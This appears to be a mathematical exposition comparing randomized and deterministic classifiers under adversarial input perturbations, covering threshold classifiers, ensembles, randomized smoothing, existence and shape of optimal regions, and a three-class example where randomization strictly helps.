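Bungert and colleagues had earlier proved the general equality geometrically, using open balls. They write the adversarial risk of a decision region $A$ as its ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times a "perimeter", which measures how much correctly labelled mass lies within $\varepsilon$ of the other region. For a randomized classifier $h$, a "total variation" replaces the perimeter, and the coarea formula expresses it as the integral of the perimeters of the sets $\{h\ge t\}$ over all levels $t$. Their proof covers every bounded measurable function, but it replaces suprema with essential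 suprema, which ignore sets of measure zero, and this requires a suitable reference measure. The pointwise argument above needs neither essential suprema nor a reference measure.

### Three points on a line

Three points lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with classes 1, 0 and 1 and masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Let $\varepsilon=0.6$, and let $h$ predict class 1 with probability 0.8 for $x\le 1$ and 0.4 for $x>1$.

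The attacker cannot move the point at 0 past 1, so $h$ misclassifies it with probability 0.2. The point at 1 can stay where it is, and $h$ misclassifies it with probability 0.8. The point at 2 cannot reach 1, so its loss is 0.6. Together,

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=0.4\cdot0.2+0.35\cdot0.8+0.25\cdot0.6=0.51 .$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the threshold classifier changes only at 0.4 and 0.8.

| Level | Threshold classifier | Points it gets wrong under attack | Risk | Share of levels |
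|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<0.4$ | 1 everywhere | 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| $0.4\le\alpha<0.8$ | 1 up to and including 1, then 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| $\alpha\ge0.8$ | 0 everywhere | 0 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

The average is $0.4\cdot0.35+0.4\cdot0.60+0.2\cdot0.65=0.51$, as the theorem requires. The best threshold classifier answers 1 everywhere and has risk 0.35, well below that of $h$.

No classifier does better on these data. Let $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ be a classifier's guaranteed probabilities of answering correctly under attack at the points 0, 1 and 2. The attacker can move the points at 0 and 1 to a common input, and likewise the points at 1 and 2, so $r_0$ and $r_2$ are each at most $1-r_1$. The guaranteed accuracy is then at most $0.4(1-r_1)+0.35r_1+0.25(1-r_1)=0.65-0.3r_1$, which is never more than 0.65.

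The risk of the threshold classifier depends on the level $\alpha$. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ it picks the more probable label, which here gives a risk of 0.60, worse than drawing the label at random according to $h$. However, thresholding at $\tfrac12$ never more than doubles the risk, so $R_\varepsilon(h^{1/2})\le 2R_\varepsilon(h)$ always holds. If the attacker can fool $h^{1/2}$ at some input, then $h$ gives the wrong label a probability of at least $\tfrac12$ at some point within the attacker's reach, so the adversarial loss of $h$ at that input is at least half that of $h^{1/2}$. The factor 2 cannot be improved. If all data have class 0 and $h$ is a constant slightly above $\tfrac12$, such as 0.51, then $h$ has risk 0.51 and $h^{1/2}$ has risk 1.

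We can compare levels by finding $M(x)$ for each input of class 0 and $m(x)$ for each input of class 1, without attacking each threshold classifier separately. When $h$ attains its infimum on each ball, the risk of $h^\alpha$ is the mass of class-0 inputs with $M(x)>\alpha$ plus the mass of class-1 inputs with $m(x)\le\alpha$. In the example, the relevant values at the points 0, 1 and 2 are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and they determine the whole table. For a neural network, an attack algorithm usually only approximates $M(x)$ and $m(x)$, and the estimated risks are then too low.

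### Randomized ensembles and weighted votes

A randomized ensemble draws classifier $f_i$ with probability $p_i$, for $i=1,\dots,M$, afresh for each query. With labels 0 and 1, its probability of answering 1 is $h(x)=\sum_i p_i f_i(x)$, so its threshold classifier is

$$h^\alpha(x)=\mathbf 1\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^M p_i f_i(x)>\alpha\Big\}.$$

This is a weighted vote that outputs label 1 if the classifiers predicting 1 have a total weight above $\alpha$. By the theorem, for some $\alpha$, weighting the same classifiers by their probabilities of being drawn gives a vote whose adversarial risk is no higher than the ensemble's.

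Only finitely many votes need checking. The sum can take at most $2^M$ values, one for each subset of the classifiers. If $0=r_1<\dots<r_p=1$ are these values, the vote is the same for all levels from $r_i$ up to but not including $r_{i+1}$, and the integral becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{p-1}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\,R_\varepsilon(h^{r_i}).$$

With equal weights, there are only $M$ different votes. For three equally likely classifiers, the three votes require at least one, at least two or all three of the classifiers to answer 1. The ensemble's adversarial risk is the average of the three votes' risks.

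The best voting threshold can give a classifier with lower adversarial risk than every member of the ensemble. Suppose class 1 has mass 0.5 at 0, class 0 has mass 0.25 at each of −2 and 2, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Let $f_1$ answer 1 to the right of −1 and $f_2$ answer 1 to the left of 1. Each gets one class-0 point wrong and has risk 0.25, so drawing one of them with equal probability also gives 0.25. If label 1 needs only one vote, the resulting classifier answers 1 everywhere and has risk 0.5. If label 1 needs both votes, the classifier answers 1 only between −1 and 1 and has risk 0.

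That last classifier is outside the set from which the ensemble was built, because the vote divides the line at two points and each member divides it at only one. The same can happen with linear classifiers in the plane or neural networks of a fixed size, so the theorem does not imply that every restricted set contains a deterministic classifier as good as its best mixture. It does imply this for finite mixtures if the set's decision regions are closed under union and intersection.

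The theorem does not cover averaging scores, which is a different operation from voting. Many classifiers compute a real-valued score for each label, and a common deterministic ensemble adds up its members' scores and picks the label with the highest total. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, construct two linear classifiers for which this is worse than using either one alone. Both data points have label 1 and lie at $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, with masses $p$ and $1-p$. One classifier outputs 1 where $x_1+x_2\ge0$ and the other where $x_1-x_2\ge0$, so each gets one point right, and it stays right under any attack with radius below $1/\sqrt2$. Adding the scores cancels $x_2$ and leaves a classifier that outputs 1 where $x_1\ge0$, which gets both points wrong and raises the adversarial risk to 1. A voting rule that outputs 1 whenever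 at least one classifier does gets both points right.

A randomized ensemble runs one member per query, while a vote that replaces the random draw may have to run all $M$. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured this trade-off between computation and robustness for deterministic ensembles that add up scores. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Four ResNet-18 networks reached 52.15% accuracy under attack when their scores were added, and 51.82% when one of the four was drawn at random for each answer. Four other networks, trained specifically for random drawing, reached 52.13% with a quarter of the computation per image that the summed ensemble needs. The theorem doesn't apply to ten classes or to added scores, but these figures suggest that a randomized ensemble can be worth using to save computation even where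 a deterministic one is about as robust.

### Noise added to the input

Another common defence adds random noise $\eta$ to the input and then applies a fixed deterministic classifier $f_0$. With two classes, its probability of answering 1 is $h(x)=\mathbb P_\eta(f_0(x+\eta)=1)$, and its threshold classifier is

$$h^\alpha(x)=\mathbf 1\big\{\mathbb P_\eta(f_0(x+\eta)=1)>\alpha\big\}.$$

At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ this is randomized smoothing, which, despite its name, defines a deterministic classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the smoothed classifier returns the label that $f_0$ gives most often under Gaussian noise. If this label has a probability above one half, then provably no sufficiently small attack changes the smoothed classifier's answer. By the theorem, for every classifier that adds noise and answers once, some smoothed classifier with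 an adjusted level $\alpha$ is at least as robust. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the smoothed classifier is guaranteed only to have at most twice the risk of the noisy one. Noise added to a network's weights can be handled in the same way, by taking the probability over the noisy weights.

Levels other than one half already have a practical use. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) sets the level far below $\tfrac12$ when certifying that an input remains labelled "unsafe" under attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, if label 1 has probability $p$ at $x$, its probability after a move of length $\delta$ is at least

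$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\delta/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer at level $\alpha$ therefore stays 1 for all moves shorter than $\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)$.

If $\sigma=0.5$ and label 1 has probability 0.6 at an input, the guaranteed radius for the answer 1 is about 0.13 at level 0.5 and about 0.77 at level 0.1. Lowering the level reduces the guaranteed radius for the answer 0. At an input where label 1 has probability 0.05, the same change reduces it from about 0.82 to about 0.18. The level that minimizes the adversarial risk depends on the attack radius and on how much mass each class has near the boundary.

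The exact probability $h(x)$ is rarely available for a neural network. In practice, the smoothed answer is a majority vote over a finite number of noisy evaluations (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). If each query uses fresh noise, the answer is still slightly random, most of all at inputs where $h(x)$ is close to the level.

Drawing the noise once and reusing it for every query avoids this. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) applies this idea to randomized classifiers in general, fixing $t$ samples of the randomness in advance and taking a majority vote over the resulting predictions. With high probability, on the order of $\log|\mathcal A|$ samples, where $\mathcal A$ is the adversary's set of options, are enough to keep the vote's adversarial loss close to that of the original classifier. For two classes, the fixed samples also form a randomized ensemble of $t$ deterministic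 classifiers, so the threshold theorem applies directly and allows vote thresholds other than one half.

An attacker also gains nothing by repeating an attempt against a deterministic classifier, because its answer to a given input is fixed. A threshold classifier that is at least as good as $h$ against one attempt is therefore at least as good as $h$ against repeated attempts.

### Training, and whether an optimum exists

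The theorem takes $h$ as given and does not show how to find a good one. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, minimizing the worst-case error directly is intractable even for deterministic networks, because it combines a search over a high-dimensional set of attacks with a non-convex search over classifiers.

Randomized classifiers can be easier to optimize than the deterministic ones that replace them. For a fixed list of classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the adversarial risk of a randomized ensemble is a convex function of the drawing probabilities, so every local minimum is a global one. The risk of a weighted vote lacks this property, because changing the weights has no effect until some total crosses the level, and then the risk can jump. For two classes, one can therefore optimize the drawing probabilities first and then choose a level that does not raise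 the risk. For the set of all measurable classifiers, Bungert and colleagues similarly call the problem over functions with values between 0 and 1 an exact convex relaxation of the deterministic problem.

The theorem also does not establish whether any classifier attains the optimal risk. Even among the threshold classifiers of a single $h$, there may be none with the lowest risk. Suppose half the mass belongs to inputs of class 1 where $h$ is 0.5 throughout the attacker's reach, and the other half to inputs of class 0 whose values of $M(x)$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The risk of $h^\alpha$ is $0.5(1-\alpha)$ for $\alpha<0.5$. It approaches 0.25 as $\alpha$ rises towards 0.5, but jumps to 0.75 at $\alpha=0.5$ because all the class-1 inputs are then misclassified. Answering 1 where $h(x)\ge0.5$ would attain 0.25 here, but no such simple change of rule settles whether the optimal risk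 is attained over all measurable classifiers.

If a randomized classifier $h$ attains the optimal risk $R^*$, then its threshold classifiers each have risk at least $R^*$ and their average risk is $R^*$. Almost every one of them therefore has risk $R^*$ and is an optimal deterministic classifier. For two classes, the theorem thus reduces the question to proving that an optimal randomized classifier exists.

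## Why an optimal deterministic classifier exists for two classes

With two classes, some deterministic classifier attains the optimal adversarial risk. The shortest proof starts from an optimal randomized classifier, which García Trillos and colleagues show to exist for any number of classes, and picks one of its threshold classifiers. Earlier proofs use limits of decision regions or a notion of perimeter. They need other assumptions but give more information about the shape of the optimal regions. According to Awasthi and colleagues, two 2020 papers on robust training implicitly assumed that an optimal deterministic classifier exists.

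### How a minimum can fail to exist

The function $1/x^2$ has infimum 0 but never equals 0. If its values tend to 0 along a sequence of inputs, then $|x|$ tends to infinity, so no subsequence of the inputs converges. An existence proof usually starts with a minimizing sequence, which is a sequence of inputs whose values tend to the infimum. It then has to show that some subsequence converges and that the value at the limit is no higher than the limit of the values.

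Decision regions can fail to converge in a different way. Divide the line into intervals of length $2^{-n}$, label them alternately 0 and 1, and let $S_n$ be the region labelled 1. As $n$ grows, the stripes become finer, and $S_n$ fills close to half of any fixed interval. For every integrable function $g$,

$$\int_{S_n} g\,dx\;\longrightarrow\;\int \tfrac12\, g\,dx .$$

In this averaged sense, known as weak convergence, the stripes converge to the constant function $\tfrac12$, which describes a randomized classifier that picks each class with probability $\tfrac12$ at every input. A weak limit of deterministic classifiers can therefore be randomized.

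For some objectives, this prevents any region from attaining the infimum. List the intervals with rational endpoints as $I_1,I_2,\dots$ and define

$$F(A)=\sum_{k}2^{-k}\,\left|\frac{|A\cap I_k|}{|I_k|}-\frac12\right| ,$$

where $|\cdot|$ around a set denotes its length. The stripes bring $F$ as close to 0 as desired. But $F(A)=0$ would require $A$ to fill exactly half of every interval, and no set does, because any set of positive length nearly fills some small intervals. Only the coin toss has value 0.

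When a classifier's stripes are narrower than $\varepsilon$, an adversary can move any input to either label, so the adversarial risk is 1. As the stripes narrow further, the classifiers approach the coin toss, which has risk $\tfrac12$, so the risk falls in the limit. Thresholding the coin toss gives the two constant classifiers. Their risks average $\tfrac12$, so at least one of them has risk no greater than the coin toss.

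Under attack, minimizing sequences can have randomized limits. In the earlier example with a red point of mass 0.7 at 0, a blue point of mass 0.3 at 1 and $\varepsilon=0.6$, every classifier that labels the points from −0.6 to 0.6 red has the optimal risk of 0.3. Beyond 0.6, the labels can alternate between red and blue in ever finer stripes of equal width without changing the risk, and the weak limit assigns each color probability 1/2 there. An existence proof must either turn such a limit back into a deterministic classifier or use a notion of convergence under which limits of regions are regions.

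### The shortest route

García Trillos and colleagues take the first option. Their result covers closed balls, Borel classifiers, every data distribution and every complete separable metric space whose closed bounded sets are compact. If $h$ is an optimal randomized classifier with risk $R^*$, the averaging argument at the end of the previous section shows that the region $\{h\ge t\}$ also has risk $R^*$ for almost every $t$. The risk can exceed $R^*$ at individual values of $t$, such as $t=0$, where the region is the whole space for every $h$.

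Finding $h$ is the only difficult step. Given $h$, the argument requires no convergence of regions and no assumption about densities. For all but countably many attack radii, every closed-ball optimum is also an open-ball optimum, so the argument carries over to open balls at those radii.

García Trillos and colleagues note that, for two classes and an adversary that perturbs points within closed balls in $\mathbb R^d$, Pydi and Jog had already shown that a universally measurable optimal classifier exists, and Frank and Niles-Weed had shown that a Borel measurable one exists.

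### Open balls: error plus perimeter

Bungert and colleagues prove existence for open balls at every attack radius. They start from the split of the risk into ordinary error and perimeter mentioned earlier. With $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ for the parts of the data distribution with labels 0 and 1, it reads

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R_0(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[\rho_0\{x\notin A:\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\}+\rho_1\{x\in A:\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}\Big].$$

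The bracket counts correctly labelled inputs in a strip of width $\varepsilon$ on each side of the boundary, so dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives something like the length of the boundary, weighted by the data near it. The perimeter is "nonlocal" because it depends on data away from the boundary. Unlike an ordinary perimeter, it can change when $A$ and its complement are swapped, because it includes only class 0 inputs outside $A$ and only class 1 inputs inside.

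If the classes do not overlap, and $\Omega$ is a region that contains class 1 and excludes class 0, the optimal classifier minimizes

$$\rho(A\,\triangle\,\Omega)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

where $A\,\triangle\,\Omega$ consists of the points in exactly one of the two regions and $\rho$ here is the distribution of the inputs. Image-processing researchers have long used objectives of this form to clean up a noisy shape. The first term keeps the result close to the original, and the second discourages a long or ragged outline.

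The four-step existence proof takes a weak limit of regions and then rounds it. Changing a region on a set of measure zero doesn't affect the weak limit, but it can change which attacks succeed. Bungert and colleagues therefore introduce a reference measure $\nu$ such that every set of $\nu$-measure zero also has probability zero, and every ball within the attacker's reach of the data has positive $\nu$-measure.

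1. *Ignore null sets.* Replace the attack by a weaker one that can exploit a label only if that label occupies positive $\nu$-measure within reach. This can only lower the risk.
2. *Repair a region.* Given $A$, find the data points whose open $\varepsilon$-balls lie in $A$ up to a $\nu$-null set, and label those balls 1 throughout. Do the same with label 0 for balls that lie outside $A$ up to a null set. The two instructions never conflict. If a ball of one kind met a ball of the other, they would share a small open ball of positive $\nu$-measure lying almost entirely both inside and outside $A$. The repaired region $A^\star$ differs from $A$ only on a $\nu$-null set, and against it the weaker attack achieves as much as the full one.
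3. *Take a weak limit.* A minimizing sequence of regions $A_n$ has a subsequence that converges weakly, with respect to $\nu$, to a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1. If $u$ is positive on a non-negligible part of a ball, then $A_n$ eventually occupies some of that ball too, and the attacker can exploit label 1 there with certainty. The same holds for label 0 where $u$ is below 1. So the risk of $u$ under the weaker attack is at most the infimum.
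4. *Round the limit.* The risk of $u$ is the average of the risks of the regions $\{u\ge t\}$, so almost every one of them is optimal against the weaker attack. Repairing such a region as in step 2 makes it optimal against the full attack.

Step 2 depends on the balls being open. If two points of different classes are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart, the closed balls around them can touch at a single point, which may have $\nu$-measure zero and yet need both labels.

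Bungert and colleagues also assume that $\nu$ is locally doubling, which means that around almost every point, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies its measure by a bounded factor. In $\mathbb R^d$ they obtain such a measure by adding a Gaussian to the data distribution if that distribution has a density or consists of finitely many points. They use the doubling condition to show that the repair changes only a null set. The condition is unnecessary in a separable space, because countably many of the relabelled balls cover all the others, and a countable union of null sets is null. $\nu$ can then be the data distribution plus small point masses on a countable dense set, so the argument works for every data distribution.

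### Closed balls: a limit of regions

Awasthi and colleagues avoid randomized classifiers altogether. They consider closed balls of any norm in $\mathbb R^d$ and assume that at least one of $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ has a density. Suppose it is $\rho_0$. In terms of enlarged regions, the risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\rho_0(A^\varepsilon)+\rho_1\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big).$$

For a sequence of sets $B_n$, let $\limsup B_n$ be the set of points that lie in infinitely many $B_n$, and $\liminf B_n$ the set of points that lie in all but finitely many.

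1. Take regions $A_n$ whose risks tend to the infimum. By a theorem that Awasthi and colleagues take from Rockafellar and Wets's book on variational analysis, some subsequence converges in distance to a closed set $K$. This means that every point of $K$ is a limit of points $a_n\in A_n$, and that any point which the regions approach infinitely often belongs to $K$. Keep only this subsequence. For the stripes, $K$ is the whole line.
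2. If $x$ is less than $\varepsilon$ from some point of $K$, then it is within $\varepsilon$ of $A_n$'s nearby points for all large $n$, so $x\in\liminf A_n^\varepsilon$. Conversely, any $x\in\limsup A_n^\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from $K$. The two limits can therefore differ only at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $K$. The points at that distance have volume zero, by the ball argument used earlier for the closed-ball enlargement, so $\rho_0$ gives both limits the same mass.
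3. Let $A=\limsup A_n$. A point within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ is within $\varepsilon$ of infinitely many $A_n$, so $A^\varepsilon\subseteq\limsup A_n^\varepsilon$. The complement of $A$ is $\liminf A_n^c$, and in the same way $(A^c)^\varepsilon\subseteq\liminf (A_n^c)^\varepsilon$.
4. Fatou's lemma, which bounds the integral of a lower limit by the lower limit of the integrals, gives

$$\begin{aligned}\lim_n R_\varepsilon(A_n)&\ge\rho_0\big(\liminf A_n^\varepsilon\big)+\rho_1\big(\liminf (A_n^c)^\varepsilon\big)\\&=\rho_0\big(\limsup A_n^\varepsilon\big)+\rho_1\big(\liminf (A_n^c)^\varepsilon\big)\;\ge\;R_\varepsilon(A).\end{aligned}$$

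The left side is the infimum, so $A$ is optimal. The equality in the middle is where the density matters. A region and its complement have opposite limits, so the upper limit must appear for one class and the lower limit for the other, while Fatou's lemma provides only lower limits. (The corresponding display in the paper interchanges the weights of the two classes, which is harmless by symmetry.)

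Step 2 can fail without the density condition, which the conference version of the paper lacked. Let class 0 be uniform on the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ in the plane, with Euclidean distance, and let $A_n$ be a copy of the stripes $S_n$ at height $\varepsilon$ above that segment. A closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a point at this height touches the segment only at the point directly below, so the enlarged region meets the segment exactly in the stripes. Between 0 and 1, $S_n$ consists of the numbers whose $n$-th binary digit is 1. Along any given subsequence of digits, almost every number has infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, so on the segment the upper limit has full measure and the lower limit has measure zero.

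Although this method fails for such data, the proof that goes through a randomized optimum still applies. The method does work if $\rho_0$ consists of countably many point masses, because one can choose a subsequence along which each of these points is eventually always in $A_n^\varepsilon$ or eventually always outside it.

Awasthi and colleagues state the theorem for universally measurable regions, but their proof that enlargement preserves universal measurability has the gap described earlier. The four steps above do not depend on that proof. If the $A_n$ are Borel, so is $\limsup A_n$, and enlarging a Borel set once always gives a universally measurable set. The argument therefore yields a region optimal among Borel regions.

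| Work | Attacks | Condition on the data | Optimal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| García Trillos and colleagues | Closed balls; open balls for all but countably many $\varepsilon$ | None | Borel |
| Bungert and colleagues | Open balls, every $\varepsilon$ | A locally doubling reference measure exists | Borel |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Closed norm balls in $\mathbb R^d$, every $\varepsilon$ | At least one class has a density | Universally measurable |

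### Unions and intersections of optimal regions

The adversarial risk of two classes is submodular, as Bungert and colleagues show:

$$R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B).$$

To see this for inputs of class 0, note that a point is within reach of $A\cup B$ exactly when it is within reach of $A$ or of $B$. A point within reach of $A\cap B$ is within reach of both, though the converse can fail. Hence

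$$\rho_0\big((A\cup B)^\varepsilon\big)+\rho_0\big((A\cap B)^\varepsilon\big)\le\rho_0(A^\varepsilon\cup B^\varepsilon)+\rho_0(A^\varepsilon\cap B^\varepsilon)=\rho_0(A^\varepsilon)+\rho_0(B^\varepsilon).$$

For class 1, the same inequality applies to the complements. The complement of a union is the intersection of the complements, and vice versa, so the same two new regions appear and the inequalities can be added.

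If $A$ and $B$ are both optimal, the right side of the submodular inequality is $2R^*$. Neither term on the left can be below $R^*$, so both equal $R^*$, and the union and intersection are also optimal. Countable unions of optimal regions are optimal too. If optimal regions $B_1\subseteq B_2\subseteq\dots$ have union $B$, then $B^\varepsilon$ is the union of the sets $B_n^\varepsilon$, while $(B^c)^\varepsilon$ lies inside every $(B_n^c)^\varepsilon$, so the risk of $B$ is at most $R^*$. Using a finite reference measure, Bungert and colleagues deduce that there are largest and smallest optimal regions, each unique up to null sets.

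Submodularity also makes the relaxation in the previous section convex. Averaging a set function over the level sets of $h$ extends it to functions $h$ with values between 0 and 1, and this extension is convex when the set function is submodular.

Union and intersection have no equally good counterpart for three labels. The larger and smaller of two predicted labels, $\max(f,g)$ and $\min(f,g)$, amount to union and intersection for labels 0 and 1, but with three labels they can increase the total loss. Suppose an input has true label 2, and the attacker can move it to $p$ or $q$. Let $f$ predict 2 at both points, and let $g$ predict 3 at $p$ and 1 at $q$. Then $f$ has loss 0 and $g$ has loss 1. But $\max(f,g)$ predicts 3 at $p$, and $\min(f,g)$ predicts 1 at $q$, so both have loss 1 and the total rises from 1 to 2. This happens because $g$ errs both above and below the true label, and the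 maximum keeps one error while the minimum keeps the other, whereas with two labels an input has only one wrong label.

García Trillos and colleagues describe a related obstacle to extending the repair step to more than two classes. With two classes, the probability of one label determines that of the other, but with more, repairing each label's probability separately can produce probabilities that sum to more than 1 at some inputs.

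### The shape of an optimal region

Optimal regions can be very irregular, but one can always smooth them. Write $A^{-\varepsilon}$ for the set of points whose whole $\varepsilon$-ball lies in $A$. The risk is then

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\rho_0(A^\varepsilon)+\rho_1(\mathcal X)-\rho_1(A^{-\varepsilon}).$$

The opening of $A$ is $(A^{-\varepsilon})^\varepsilon$, the union of all $\varepsilon$-balls that fit inside $A$. The closing of $A$ is $(A^\varepsilon)^{-\varepsilon}$, which adds to $A$ every point that is not in any $\varepsilon$-ball disjoint from $A$. On the real line, the opening removes intervals of $A$ shorter than $2\varepsilon$, and the closing fills gaps in $A$ shorter than $2\varepsilon$.

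Neither operation raises the risk. The closing has the same enlargement $A^\varepsilon$ as $A$, and the opening has the same set $A^{-\varepsilon}$ of points whose $\varepsilon$-balls lie inside it. Any set $B$ between the opening and the closing therefore satisfies $B^\varepsilon\subseteq A^\varepsilon$ and $B^{-\varepsilon}\supseteq A^{-\varepsilon}$, so $R_\varepsilon(B)\le R_\varepsilon(A)$. Every point that these operations relabel was already within $\varepsilon$ of a point with the other label, so its original label did not lower the risk.

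For closed balls, Awasthi and colleagues use the same operations to find an optimal region in which every point lies in some closed $\varepsilon$-ball contained in the region, and another optimal region whose complement has this property. They call the property pseudo-certifiable robustness. Certified robustness at a point is stronger because it requires every point in the ball centred there to have the same label. A classifier that uses both labels on $\mathbb R^d$ cannot meet this requirement near its decision boundary.

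In $\mathbb R^d$ with Euclidean distance and open balls, Bungert and colleagues construct an optimal classifier whose boundary is locally the graph of a differentiable function. The gradient changes by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance moved. Their construction starts from any optimal classifier and draws a smooth surface between its opening and its closing, using smoothed versions of the distances to the two sets. The result holds even if the data are isolated points or the Bayes classifier for clean data has a ragged boundary. They do not claim the cube root is the best possible rate.

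The boundary of an optimal region cannot always be smooth at scale $\varepsilon$. Bungert and colleagues place four equal masses at the corners $(\pm\varepsilon,\pm\varepsilon)$ of a square and give diagonally opposite corners the same label. The open $\varepsilon$-balls around the corners do not overlap, so the optimal risk is 0. A region attains this risk exactly when it contains both class-1 balls and avoids both class-0 balls. The boundary of such a region has to bend sharply in the gap at the centre of the square. No optimal region has a boundary that can be touched at every point from both sides by balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that stay on their own side. The largest radius that can work is $(\sqrt2-1)\varepsilon$, about $0.41\varepsilon$.

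### In what sense the optimum is unique

The four corners have infinitely many optimal regions, which differ only in places where the label does not affect the risk. In 2024, Natalie Frank proposed a notion of uniqueness that ignores such differences. Two optimal regions $A$ and $B$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel region that contains $A\cap B$ and lies inside $A\cup B$ is also optimal. The optimum is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense.

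By this definition, the four-corner example has a unique optimum, and so does the example with masses 0.7 and 0.3, where only the labels from −0.6 to 0.6 matter. If both masses are 0.5, the optimum is not unique, because "red everywhere" and "blue everywhere" both have the optimal risk of 0.5. The cut halfway between the points lies between these two classifiers but has risk 1.

Two optimal regions $A$ and $B$ are equivalent whenever their intersection $I=A\cap B$ and union $U=A\cup B$ divide the unavoidable loss between the classes in the same way. By submodularity, $I$ and $U$ are also optimal. Suppose that $\rho_0(I^\varepsilon)=\rho_0(U^\varepsilon)$, so that both lose the same mass of class 0. Since their total risks agree, they also lose the same mass of class 1. For any region between $I$ and $U$, the loss on each class lies between its values for $I$ and $U$, which are equal, so that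 region is optimal as well. The condition fails in the example with equal masses, where one constant classifier puts the entire loss on the blue class and the other puts it on the red class.

### What happens as the attack radius shrinks

At $\varepsilon=0$ the optimal regions are the ordinary Bayes classifiers, which can differ wherever both labels are equally likely. For small $\varepsilon$, the ordinary error is the main term in $R_0(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$, and the perimeter determines which region is best among those with nearly the same error. Bungert and Stinson's *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under conditions on the class densities, optimal regions converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. The perimeter in this limit is local, with weights that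 depend on the two densities.

For example, let class 1 have density 0.1 between −1 and 0, let both classes have density 0.3 between 0 and 1, and let class 0 have density 0.3 between 1 and 2. Every cut between 0 and 1, with label 1 to its left, is a Bayes classifier with error 0.3. The adversarial risks differ:

| Region labelled 1 | Adversarial risk for small $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | $0.3+0.6\varepsilon$ |
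| Up to 0 | $0.3+0.4\varepsilon$ |
| Up to $-\varepsilon$ | $0.3+0.2\varepsilon$ |

The best cut is at $-\varepsilon$. It loses accuracy on a thin strip of class 1, where data are sparse, but the attacker cannot move any class-0 input across the boundary. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this cut moves to 0, so the limit is the Bayes classifier that assigns the whole tied interval to class 0.

The cut at 0 has a boundary term of $0.4\varepsilon$, twice that of the shifted cut. The limiting perimeter therefore has to account for small shifts that lower this term while $\varepsilon$ is still positive, so it cannot just add the two densities on either side of the boundary. In higher dimensions, *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* shows that the perimeter's weight can also depend on the direction of the boundary, but only where both densities jump.

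## Three or more classes: where randomized classifiers do strictly better

With three classes, three data points are enough for a randomized classifier to have a lower adversarial risk than every deterministic one. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) solves the three-point case for arbitrary masses and develops the theory later used to prove that an optimal randomized classifier exists for any number of classes.

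### Three balls that meet only in pairs

Three points $x_1,x_2,x_3$, each from a different class and with mass $\tfrac13$, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The radius $\varepsilon$ is large enough that any two of the closed $\varepsilon$-balls around them overlap, but small enough that no input lies in all three. The attacker can therefore move any two of the points to a common input, but not all three.

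A deterministic classifier is correct on $x_1$ under every attack only if it assigns label 1 to the whole ball around $x_1$. That ball overlaps the balls around $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the attacker can then move either point to an input with label 1. A deterministic classifier therefore protects at most one of the three points, and its risk is at least $\tfrac23$. The classifier that assigns label 1 everywhere attains this risk.

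A randomized classifier can answer $i$ or $j$ with probability $\tfrac12$ each wherever the balls around $x_i$ and $x_j$ overlap, and answer $i$ in the rest of the ball around $x_i$. These rules never conflict, because no input lies in two different overlaps. The attacker does best by moving every point into an overlap, where the classifier is still right half the time, so the classifier's risk is $\tfrac12$.

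No classifier does better. Let $r_i$ be the lowest probability of label $i$ within reach of $x_i$. Since any two of the points can end up at the same input,

$$r_1+r_2\le1,\qquad r_1+r_3\le1,\qquad r_2+r_3\le1 .$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $r_1+r_2+r_3\le\tfrac32$, so the three probabilities average at most $\tfrac12$. The randomization gap is $\tfrac23-\tfrac12=\tfrac16$. With only two classes, two of the three points would share a label, and a deterministic classifier could protect both.

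For example, take the points $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are $\sqrt2$ apart. The midpoint of any two is $\sqrt2/2\approx0.707$ from each, and the centre of the triangle is $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$ from all three.

| Attack radius | Balls that meet | Deterministic optimum | Randomized optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.707 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.707 to just below 0.816 | Every pair, but not all three | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
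| 0.816 and above | All three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

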